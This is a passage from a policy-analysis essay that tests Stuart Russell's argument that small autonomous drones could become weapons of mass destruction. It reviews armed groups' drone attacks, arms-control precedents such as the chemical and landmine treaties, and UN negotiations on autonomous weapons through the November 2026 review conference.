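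These figures allow a rough check on how many people each drone kills. UN monitors attributed 562 civilian deaths and injuries across Ukraine in September 2026 to short-range drones, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Even if all 562 had happened in Kherson, each casualty would have taken 11 to 19 drones at the August rate. Across all weapons, about one in seven of September's civilian casualties died. If the same was true of drone casualties, there was at most one death for every 80 to 140 drones.

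At that rate, a million drones would kill between 7,000 and 13,000 people, far fewer than an atomic bomb would. The toll is close to that of the illustrative case in which a tenth of the working drones get past the defences and a tenth of those kill somebody.

The true rate in Kherson is lower, because many of the casualties happened elsewhere in Ukraine. But a surprise attack on another city could be much deadlier. Almost 80% of Kherson's pre-war population has left, and those who remain listen for drones and know where the nearest basement is. People elsewhere would be in crowded streets with no nets or jammers. On the other hand, skilled pilots guide the drones in Kherson, and nobody has shown that software can find people in a city as well as those pilots do.

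### Armed groups since 2018

The attack that prompted Scharre's prediction took place in January 2018, when an unidentified Syrian rebel group sent 13 home-made drones with small bombs against Russia's bases at Khmeimim and Tartus. Russia said it had shot down or taken control of all 13, and it reported no casualties. Several later attacks have been bigger or deadlier.

| Date | Target | Drones | Deaths |
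|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Russian bases in Syria | 13 | none reported |
| September 2019 | Saudi oil plants | 18, plus 7 cruise missiles | none reported |
| October 2023 | Military academy in Homs, Syria | several | at least 89 |
| January 2024 | Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan | 1 | 3 |
| March 2024 | Ships in and near the Red Sea | at least 28 | none reported |

Armed groups may not have acted alone in some of these attacks. The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed the attack on the Saudi oil plants. They have Iranian-supplied drones and had attacked Saudi facilities before, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Use of Drones in Unconventional Warfare*, but never on that scale. The United States and several European governments blamed Iran. Nobody claimed the attack on the graduation ceremony in Homs. The Syrian government blamed terrorists with foreign support,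 and its health ministry put the death toll at 89.

The number of drones was a poor predictor of the number of deaths. In March 2024 American and allied forces shot down at least 28 Houthi drones in one morning and reported no casualties. International Policy Digest's *The New Arsenal of the Stateless* describes how, two months earlier, a single drone killed three American soldiers and wounded others at Tower 22. The Houthis were attacking some of the best-defended ships in the world, while the people in Homs were standing together in the open.

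Most attacks have been much smaller. In October 2023 Iranian-backed militias attacked American bases in Iraq and Syria with one or two drones at a time. American forces stopped most of them, but Pettyjohn and Campbell note that months of such attacks injured troops and used up interceptors. According to War on the Rocks, Mexican drug cartels, jihadists in Africa and Hamas have also used armed drones since 2017.

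In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have used drones in their war against the army, which began in 2023. The UN counted at least 1,390 civilians killed in the first half of 2026, more than 80% of them by drones, according to a press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Drones killed at least another 306 people in the first three weeks of October, in strikes that the UN attributed to both sides, allAfrica reported. The totals include the army's strikes, so they do not show how many people the RSF killed.

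### Was Scharre right?

Scharre's 2018 forecast of more, larger and more autonomous attacks has partly come true. Attacks have become far more common, and some have killed many more people than the 2018 attack in Syria. The number of drones per attack has grown more slowly, from 13 to 28 in six years. There is less evidence of greater autonomy. Many of these drones follow a preprogrammed course, as those in Syria did, and no well-documented attack by an armed group has involved drones that chose their own human targets or cooperated as a swarm.

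He also thought that such groups were unlikely to obtain enough capable drones to justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". So far he has been right. The death toll of 89 in Homs is within the range of ordinary bombings. In Sudan, drone strikes killed more than a thousand civilians within six months, but over many attacks by two forces, one of them a national army.

Governments do give drones to armed groups when it serves their interests, which weakens another of Scharre's arguments, that governments would be as careful with small military drones as they are with grenades and rocket launchers. Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis and to militias in Iraq. eNCA's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026) reports that the Sudanese army has displayed drones that it says foreign countries gave to the RSF. Scharre was thinking mainly of terrorists in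 Western countries, and his argument still holds there.

### Would armed groups buy them?

Ware writes that terrorists could obtain autonomous weapons by building them, buying them, or getting them through leaks. He thinks all three routes are realistic, though he considers a mass-casualty attack unlikely.

The hardest step for an armed group would be building the weapons in quantity. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that within a few months his field could make a single quadcopter able to find a particular person in a building. He guessed that a miniature, mass-produced weapon would take less than two years, but only with an effort like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. No terrorist group could organise that, so Russell's estimate implies that a government would have to develop the weapon first.

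The drones armed groups use today support this. Most groups fly hobby drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and larger military models require a state sponsor, according to Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*. GlobalSpec's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* points out that Ukraine's most advanced drone operations depend on money, technical skill, infrastructure and purpose-built software. But hobby drones keep getting cheaper and better, and flying them takes little training, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* observes. A group that could afford ten in 2018 can probably afford more and better ones now.

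Russell expects groups to buy the weapons after major powers have mass-produced them. That condition is now partly met. Russia and Ukraine make FPV drones by the million, yet no armed group is known to have used thousands of them in one attack. This counts somewhat against him, but it is not a fair test. FPV drones need pilots, so a group with 50 pilots would gain little from a stock of 10,000 drones. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also use up most of the drones their countries make, which leaves few for anyone else.

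The end of the war would be a better test. Factories able to make millions of drones a year would lose their main customer, and some would look for new buyers. After the Cold War, surplus Kalashnikovs from eastern Europe ended up in conflicts in Africa and elsewhere. At $400 each, 10,000 FPV drones would cost $4 million, which the richer armed groups could afford. If software could replace the pilots by then, a group that controls territory, like the RSF or the Houthis, could store and launch that many drones far more easily than a terrorist cell in a Western country.

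## Would a treaty prevent mass production?

If armed groups cannot build small autonomous drones in quantity, they have to get them from someone else's factories. Russell wants a treaty to stop those factories from making the weapons, though he does not expect it to stop every home-made one. The history of chemical weapons supports this idea, but armies had little use for gas, whereas they now depend on small drones.

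### Keeping large quantities off the market

Russell told Crowder that chemical weapons are very low-tech, but nobody mass-produces them, because a treaty forbids it. "The whole point is you keep large quantities off the market," he said. A few dozen home-made autonomous drones would not defeat the purpose of a similar treaty, since a group with so few could use human pilots instead. Russell told the Dutch parliament that the remaining threat from home-made weapons "may remain manageable" if industry cooperated.

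*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse AI, concludes that arms control talks and norms are unlikely to stop motivated armed groups from carrying out attacks. That is probably true of attacks with a few drones. But a group that could not make thousands of drones itself would have to buy them, and a treaty could leave it without a supplier.

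There is also a historical reason to restrict production and not only use. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examined attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. In the world wars, militaries broke rules against gas, unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of cities when they thought they had to. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint might have been easier if militaries had not already had the weapons when war began.

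### The precedents

Russell compares his argument to one American scientists made about biological weapons. In 1966 a group of biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. According to Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that biological weapons would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped start negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them.

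Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. A superpower with expensive weapons has good reason to discourage cheap ones that others could copy, including drones. But Nixon could hope to keep biological weapons rare by not perfecting them. The United States could no longer keep small attack drones rare by giving them up, because Russia and Ukraine already make them by the million.

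The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a massive new biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. Russell told Crowder that the convention's big weakness was that it had no verification and did not require industry to cooperate. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a UCLA political scientist replies to Russell that the major powers could accept this weakness because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. He argues that Soviet cheating therefore did not greatly harm their security. He expects these powers to keep autonomous weapons because such weapons will probably do things that no others can.

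Nuclear powers have another way to destroy a city, so they could give up drones intended only for that. But the same drones would also be useful against soldiers, and nuclear weapons cannot replace them for that purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent for Russell's claim because it controls a technology that civilian industry also uses. Russell explained that if a customer orders 500 tons of a chemical that could go into a weapon, the supplier has to find out who the customer is. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles under international verification by 2022. Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the convention, so the ban is imperfect, but Russell claims only that it prevents mass production.

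However, the convention required armies to give up much less than a treaty on drones would. Gas caused less than 1% of the deaths in the First World War, and it killed few soldiers who had protective equipment. In the Second World War the main powers all had stocks of it, but they expected that using it would bring retaliation without winning battles. Gas still had some military value because it forced the enemy to fight in masks. Armies can therefore give up a somewhat useful weapon, but small drones are more useful than gas was, since they cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine.

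Anti-personnel landmines are more like small drones because they are cheap, factories can make them by the million, and they kill without anyone choosing the victim. Six groups began campaigning to ban them in 1992, and five years later 122 states signed a treaty against producing, stockpiling, transferring or using them. States have since destroyed more than 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals, although the treaty has no formal inspection system.

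The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A similar treaty on drones might reduce the number of manufacturers but still leave out the countries best able to supply everyone else.

The oldest precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The Russian military had developed a bullet that could explode inside a person's body, and Russian diplomats feared an arms race. European powers agreed to ban explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds "at least approximately". Armies now routinely use tracer bullets, small grenades and exploding bullets for destroying equipment, all of which the declaration's wording prohibits. But they have rarely used bullets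 meant to explode inside the body, which are the weapons the ban was intended to prevent. Armies lost little by giving these up, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action.

| Weapon | Military value | Could others detect cheating? | Technology in everyday civilian use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | low for states with nuclear weapons | poorly | yes |
| Chemical weapons | limited against protected troops | fairly well, through inspections and industry reports | yes |
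| Anti-personnel landmines | considerable | partly, through states' reports and evidence from battlefields | mostly no |
| Exploding bullets | little more than ordinary bullets | fairly well once armies used them | no |
| Small autonomous drones | probably high | poorly if only the software differs | yes |

No precedent combines all three difficulties that small drones present, and Russell has endorsed a statement that the comparison has limits. *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) reports that he signed a pledge against autonomous weapons that year. The pledge's text, which DV Hardware reprinted, describes these weapons' characteristics as "quite different" from those of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

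### The same drone with different software

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, because the difference may lie only in the software. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even if a government let inspectors examine its software, it could install a banned program after they left. It could do so quickly and on many weapons, whereas building more missiles takes time. A long-standing supporter of a ban raises the same difficulty in Communications of the ACM, noting that lethal autonomy is a set of features that many weapons could have, and that an army could hide its use of them.

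Nuclear inspectors have had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron readings to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, only one of which a treaty banned. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious model in nuclear arms control for checking software. Governments also have a reason to refuse inspections. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the openness that proves a country is obeying a treaty can also show its rivals where it is vulnerable.

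Events since 2017 have made this problem worse for Russell's argument. He expected the major powers to mass-produce autonomous weapons, which a treaty could forbid. Instead, Russia and Ukraine are mass-producing piloted drones, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave legal. Many of these drones would need better processors and new software before they could hunt people by themselves. But if armies fit such processors for other reasons, such as guiding the last stretch of flight, the drones might then need only a software update. A ban on making autonomous weapons would then do little to limit how many an army could have.

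Russell proposed a partial solution in May 2022. Manufacturers could design piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that nobody could convert them into autonomous weapons by changing the software alone. This would address his concern about scale, because copying a program to a million drones takes almost no effort, but someone would have to alter each drone's hardware separately. Inspectors could also check a circuit more easily than a program. However, armies in Ukraine want software to complete an attack when jamming cuts off the pilot, so they would probably resist any rule that made this harder.

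Drones are physical objects, so intelligence agencies can look for signs of mass production. A factory that makes 20,000 armed drones a day needs a large workforce and a steady supply of parts and explosives. A finished stockpile would be much harder to find if Russell is right that a million drones would fit in one container. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control, classes AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable and violations as unobservable. That may be true of AI in general, but sceptics sometimes treat drones as if they were only software.

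Another worry is that a treaty would hold back civilian research. Russell replied to the Dutch parliamentarians that biology and chemistry flourish even though biological and chemical weapons are illegal. He thought a treaty might make AI researchers more willing to work on defence, since they would no longer fear their results would end up in autonomous weapons. That is a good answer about research, but it does not help distinguish civilian drone parts from military ones.

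### A minimum size

In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group included AI researchers and people with experience in the armed forces, arms control and diplomacy. Russell, who took part, writes that the discussion seemed to be getting nowhere until they considered a limited ban, which would require autonomous weapons to exceed a minimum weight and carry a minimum amount of explosive. This would rule out small anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would have to worry about falling behind a rival.

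Russell and Scharre also signed a joint proposal that October, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), with other experts who disagreed about the weapons. Russell had criticised the claim by one of them, Ron Arkin, that robots could reduce civilian casualties. The signatories acknowledged that autonomous weapons are dangerous and that AI might reduce harm to civilians. They proposed a temporary moratorium, instead of a permanent ban, on lethal autonomous weapons that target people. The compromise discussed at Tegmark's house had depended on a weapon's size, not its target. The signatories also suggested that drone manufacturers should know their customers and report suspicious bulk purchases, as chemical companies do.

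The effect of a minimum size for autonomous weapons depends on where states set it. A minimum slightly larger than a tin of shoe polish would outlaw the weapon in *Slaughterbots* but allow autonomous versions of the much larger FPV drones. It would therefore not prevent mass production, but it would make a very large attack harder to deliver, since a million of the larger drones would fill hundreds of containers instead of one.

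A higher limit would also cover autonomous FPV drones, but inspectors would again have to distinguish them from piloted ones. Scharre and Lamberth suggest prohibiting all small armed drones, whether piloted or autonomous. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. Inspectors could then check a drone's size and weight and ignore its programming. But a limit high enough to include FPV drones would require Ukraine to give up one of its main weapons during a war.

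Russell thinks a size limit would be better than nothing but "far from ideal", because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pressing for a lower limit, and a black market would probably develop. A size limit would lack the moral simplicity of the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which even prohibit using in war the irritant gases that police may use at home.

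History supports some of these doubts. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans such as "no gas" lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. They also think rules on new weapons are more likely to last if they concern a weapon's purpose rather than technical details that may change. Armies ignored the 400-gram limit, for example, but mostly respected its purpose. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM in 2015 that no arms company sold them.

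Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) advocated a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would also be based on purpose. Its weakness is that a drone's purpose may exist only in its software, which is harder to inspect than its weight and size.

### Controls on civilian drones

Russell argued in May 2022 that there is "no practical way" to stop the software from spreading once someone has adapted it for killing, so governments have to control the drones. He wanted manufacturers of civilian drones to check who their customers are and to install kill switches and geofencing, which keeps a drone within a permitted area. Intelligence agencies would watch for people stockpiling parts or setting up assembly lines. He compared these measures to American limits on how much uranium a person may own.

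Geofencing and kill switches are probably the weakest of these measures. Russell conceded to Crowder that all computer security can be defeated, though he still thought it useful. Customer checks fit his argument better because they focus on quantity. Most buyers need only one drone, and authorities could reasonably question someone who wanted 10,000. Light-show companies buy thousands for legitimate reasons, but there are few of them.

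Checks on complete drones would not cover motors, batteries and cameras, which have many other uses. The article in Communications of the ACM notes the sceptics' view that civilian parts make it impossible to keep autonomous weapons from armed groups. This argument is strong for small numbers of drones but weaker for tens of thousands, because a group would still have to assemble them. A treaty would need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies make so many of the parts.

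Governments might control specialised computer chips more easily. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting AI chips if only a few countries can make them and the weapon cannot work without them. If Russell is right that the smallest autonomous drones will need special-purpose chips, restricting chip sales could delay those drones. It would have little effect on larger drones, which can carry ordinary processors.

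The political scientist who replied to Russell wanted governments to prioritize stopping the spread of advanced autonomous weapons and develop rules on their use later. The major powers would find this easier to accept than a ban, since they could keep their own weapons. He admitted that it might not work, and that countries without the weapons would need security guarantees. Scharre and Lamberth explain that such agreements mostly slow the spread of a technology, and that their success depends on how hard it is for other countries to build the weapon themselves. Small drones, unlike nuclear weapons, are not very hard to build.

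Russell thinks controls on civilian drones would be pointless if armed groups could buy autonomous weapons from arms companies. His example is the Turkish Kargu drone, which reached forces in Libya despite a UN arms embargo. He concludes that the major powers have every reason to support a treaty that also binds manufacturers. The example supports his point about exports, but it also shows that binding rules fail when governments do not enforce them.

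### Which measure fits the danger?

Russell's argument depends on the number of drones, so limiting how many each country may own would address it most directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such limits for nuclear missiles, but the missiles were large and only two countries had to agree. Russia and Ukraine make FPV drones in far greater numbers and soon use most of them, so inspectors could hardly keep count.

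Restrictions on how armies use autonomous weapons would help less. CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) proposed limiting where and for how long the weapons may operate, designing them to attack only military equipment, and testing them regularly. These rules could prevent many accidents, but a government could obey all of them in peacetime while building an enormous stockpile.

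A ban on producing and stockpiling all armed drones below a low size limit would best address the danger of a few people attacking with a container of small drones. Since it would cover piloted and autonomous drones alike, inspectors would not need to examine any software. Armies would lose little, because they mostly want drones with longer range and more explosive. Russell fears that a size limit would legitimise larger weapons, but states could avoid this by also adopting the prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. They could act before anyone depended on small armed drones, as they did with blinding lasers.

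Such a ban would not cover FPV drones. Governments would need export controls and checks on bulk buyers to keep armed groups from getting large numbers of them after the war in Ukraine. Neither measure would stop a government that already had millions of piloted drones from making them autonomous. A treaty could forbid this and require hardware that made the conversion slower, but it would come too late to prevent mass production.

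## How the argument fared in UN diplomacy, 2014 to 2026

States have not agreed to any of these measures and, after 12 years of talks, have not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their official texts contain only part of Russell's argument. The UN General Assembly has expressed concern about an arms race and about armed groups obtaining the weapons, but the draft rules written in Geneva deal almost entirely with humanitarian law. Neither those rules nor the Assembly's 2025 resolution mentions mass destruction.

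### Reactions to Russell in Geneva

Before Russell spoke at the UN in 2015, governments were already focused on whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, had warned in a 2013 report that the weapons might not be able to, and Russell names this fear as one of the main reasons for the first Geneva meeting in 2014. Heyns also warned that the weapons might make states readier to go to war and that criminals and armed groups might get hold of them.

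Russell's talk in April 2015 delighted the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors but displeased the American and British delegates, according to his account in Issues in Science and Technology. He had hoped instead to win over powerful governments by appealing to their self-interest.

The warm reception does not show that he changed anyone's mind. Pakistan had called for a ban in 2013 and Cuba in 2014. None of the three countries was likely to lead the world in AI weapons, so they would have given up little under a treaty that restrained stronger rivals. Their diplomats had reason to welcome almost any argument for one.

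The American and British coolness is just as hard to interpret. If Russell is right that both governments wanted to stay ahead of their enemies, they may have believed his forecast and drawn the opposite conclusion. Russell himself wrote this account, about seven years after the diplomats heard him in 2015, and he does not quote any of them.

When Russell addressed the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. He was wrong if he meant autonomous weapons in general, because a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu drone that same year, and weapons that select targets by software have since killed people in Ukraine. His forecast could still prove right for the palm-sized weapon in *Slaughterbots*, which no army appears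 to have fielded.

Russia still opposes new rules, but events have led it to replace this objection with another. In September 2026 its delegate told a meeting in Geneva that "already at this stage" Russia saw big advantages in autonomous weapons, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

### The guiding principles and the failure of 2021

In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider the risk that the weapons will spread and that terrorists will obtain them, which is part of Russell's concern. The principle also covers physical security and protection against hacking, so it treats terrorism mainly as a question of how well governments guard their weapons. That is closer to Scharre's view than to Russell's, because Russell wants to limit how many weapons exist.

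Most of the other principles concern humanitarian law, human responsibility and legal reviews of new weapons. One warns against treating the technology as if it were human, a problem Russell had encountered with pictures of the Terminator. Another describes the CCW as a suitable forum because it seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations. That balance does not cover Russell's 2015 question of whether these weapons would make states themselves less secure.

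The parties had a chance to go further at their Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021 (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). At review conferences, which take place about every five years, the parties can decide to negotiate new protocols. Public attention was unusually high. The second *Slaughterbots* film had come out two weeks earlier, and the BBC broadcast Russell's lecture on AI in warfare that month.

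The conference did not agree to negotiate. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russell writes that it and Russia "combined forces" to prevent any discussion of a binding instrument. Britain, Israel and Australia supported them to some extent. The conference told the GGE to keep considering proposals and to develop possible measures by consensus.

At about that time, Russell counted 30 countries that supported a treaty, but the governments he most needed to persuade were not among them. Delegates usually arrive with instructions from their capitals, so the films and lectures may have had some effect even though two weeks of publicity did not make those governments change their instructions.

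### The General Assembly votes

Russell predicted in his 2022 essay that diplomacy on autonomous weapons would "inevitably" move to the UN General Assembly. All 193 UN members have a vote in the Assembly, and none can veto its resolutions, which are not binding. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member also has a vote, and then to the full Assembly.

In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement about autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. A year later, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The General Assembly then adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

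The committee approved that resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, after 11 votes on individual provisions. According to a report from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2023), Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. China and Israel were among those that abstained.

The committee has voted on a new resolution each year since. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots (2025) give the committee's results for those two years. The full Assembly's 2023 and 2024 totals come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and its 2025 total comes from the UN's record.

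| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 |

In October 2026, the month before the next review conference, 163 states voted in committee for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

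Small changes in these totals are weak evidence of a change in opinion, because the totals also depend on which states attend. The rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 came entirely from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which recorded votes in favour only in the full Assembly. In 2023 the total fell by 12 between the committee and Assembly votes. The best comparison for the committee's 163 votes in 2026 is therefore its 156 the year before, and even that increase may partly reflect attendance.

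The large majorities also do not show that as many governments want a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution even though it opposed binding rules. That resolution mainly asked Guterres to collect governments' views. The next one set up consultations in New York for all states, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support all three resolutions even if it considered Russell's scenario of a million drones unrealistic.

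### What the Assembly took up

The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) contains more of Russell's argument than the CCW's texts do. The Assembly expressed concern about an emerging arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Russell had warned of nearly all these dangers, and the 2015 open letter predicted an arms race that would end with the weapons in the hands of terrorists and warlords.

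However, the Assembly did not include Russell's distinctive claim. It did not mention mass destruction, small drones, or how many weapons one person could launch. In the preamble, it also acknowledged that new technologies could sometimes help protect civilians, which is the American argument for autonomous weapons.

The Assembly would probably have listed much the same concerns if Russell had never gone to Geneva. Heyns had raised several of them in 2013, and diplomats have long used similar language about other weapons, such as the reference to "non-State actors" in Security Council Resolution 1540. Russell may have helped to keep these concerns on diplomats' minds, but that can't be determined from the resolution's wording.

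The American submission for Guterres's 2024 report shows that the United States had weighed the dangers to security and rejected arms control as the remedy. Guterres used the report to repeat his call for a treaty by 2026, but he based the prohibition he wanted on human control and compliance with humanitarian law rather than on scale.

### What the draft rules left out

In 2023, the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate the elements of an instrument "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention" (United Nations, 2025). The convention's purpose is to limit suffering in war, so this wording directed the group towards humanitarian law from the start.

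The chair's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) contains nothing about mass destruction, proliferation, arms races or terrorism. The draft is dated 18 December 2025, 17 days after the Assembly adopted its resolution. Its five parts describe the weapons, confirm that existing law applies to them, set out prohibitions and requirements for human control, recommend testing and training, and assign responsibility for violations. It covers armed groups only by implication, because they can be "parties to an armed conflict" and so have duties under humanitarian law.

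| Text | Mass destruction | Spread to armed groups | Arms race | Number of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | no | yes, as a risk to consider | no | no |
| Assembly resolution, December 2025 | no | yes, as a concern | yes | no |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | no | no | no | only as a limit on an operation |

The rolling text recommends that states restrict "the scale of the operation", including the number of engagements the weapons can undertake autonomously, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. It is unclear how this would apply to a million small drones. A government might argue that each drone complies because it attacks only once. But the limit applies to the operation as a whole, and nobody could plausibly claim to anticipate the effects of a million separate attacks across a city. On that reading, the rule would forbid the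 attack Russell fears but not preparations for it.

A second provision bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law, except for the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. Because it applies only to weapons that have no lawful use, it falls short of the rule Russell wants, even though it covers production and exports as well as use. An army could say that its small drones were meant for enemy soldiers in a trench far from any civilians, and if that use was lawful, the rule would let it make as many as it liked.

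The rolling text also contains no minimum size or weight, the compromise that Russell and others discussed in Boston in 2019.

### The consensus report of September 2026

Support for negotiating from the rolling text grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to do so. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) calls their statement one of the highlights of that session. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots.

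The GGE's final session nearly ended without agreement. On its last day, 4 September, Le Poidevin reported that opposition from the US and Russia had put the result in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom for continuing a meeting past its deadline, and asked delegates to return at 7.30 that evening. They adopted the report by consensus that night. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

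Human Rights Watch (2026) had warned delegates that anything weaker than the chair's draft would undo the progress of the previous 12 years, but the final report was weaker. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the absence of practical guidance on human control and of a reference to ethics. The ICRC notes that the draft of July 2026 had already dropped a restriction, found in previous versions of the rolling text, that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

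These losses all concerned humanitarian protection. The mass-destruction argument was already absent from the rolling text nine months before Russia and the United States made their last-minute deletions, so they did not remove it. Russia, Britain, Austria, China, South Africa, Switzerland, Panama, South Korea, India, France, Italy, the United States and Japan all commented on the report at the preparatory meeting, and the transcript does not record any of them mentioning mass destruction, terrorists or the number of weapons. South Africa came closest when it spoke of rising military spending and international tension.

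The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. This did not resolve the main disagreement. Austria wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiations and said that more discussion would not settle the remaining questions. Türkiye had already said, according to another UN transcript, that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

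### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Both men argued for a treaty without using Russell's claim about scale.

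Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an agency report, puts the number of countries that agreed with them at around 100. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument in principle, including some that are not parties to the CCW, and about a dozen that oppose one.

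Russia wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep humans in control. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations then carried on informally to get around its veto.

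The United States proposed five more years of work on voluntary rules. In September it had asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal or technical issues. That request had some justification, since the GGE had run out of time on questions such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. But five years is a long time when both sides in Ukraine change their drones every few months.

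Resistance extended beyond Russia and the United States, the countries campaigners mostly blamed. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred to speak of an "international instrument". Russia's veto made it easy for these governments to avoid saying what rules they would have accepted.

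Negotiators announced a deal at about 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and the experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. According to a Brazilian diplomat, states that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

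The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. In 2023 the parties asked only for the elements of an instrument, but now they expect the instrument itself. The deadline is also closer to what supporters wanted than to the five years the United States sought. One diplomat said that military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but also compared it to a glass that might be half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, saw only two more years of delay. Fihn is right that nobody has to accept binding rules in 2028, because the parties will still decide by consensus.

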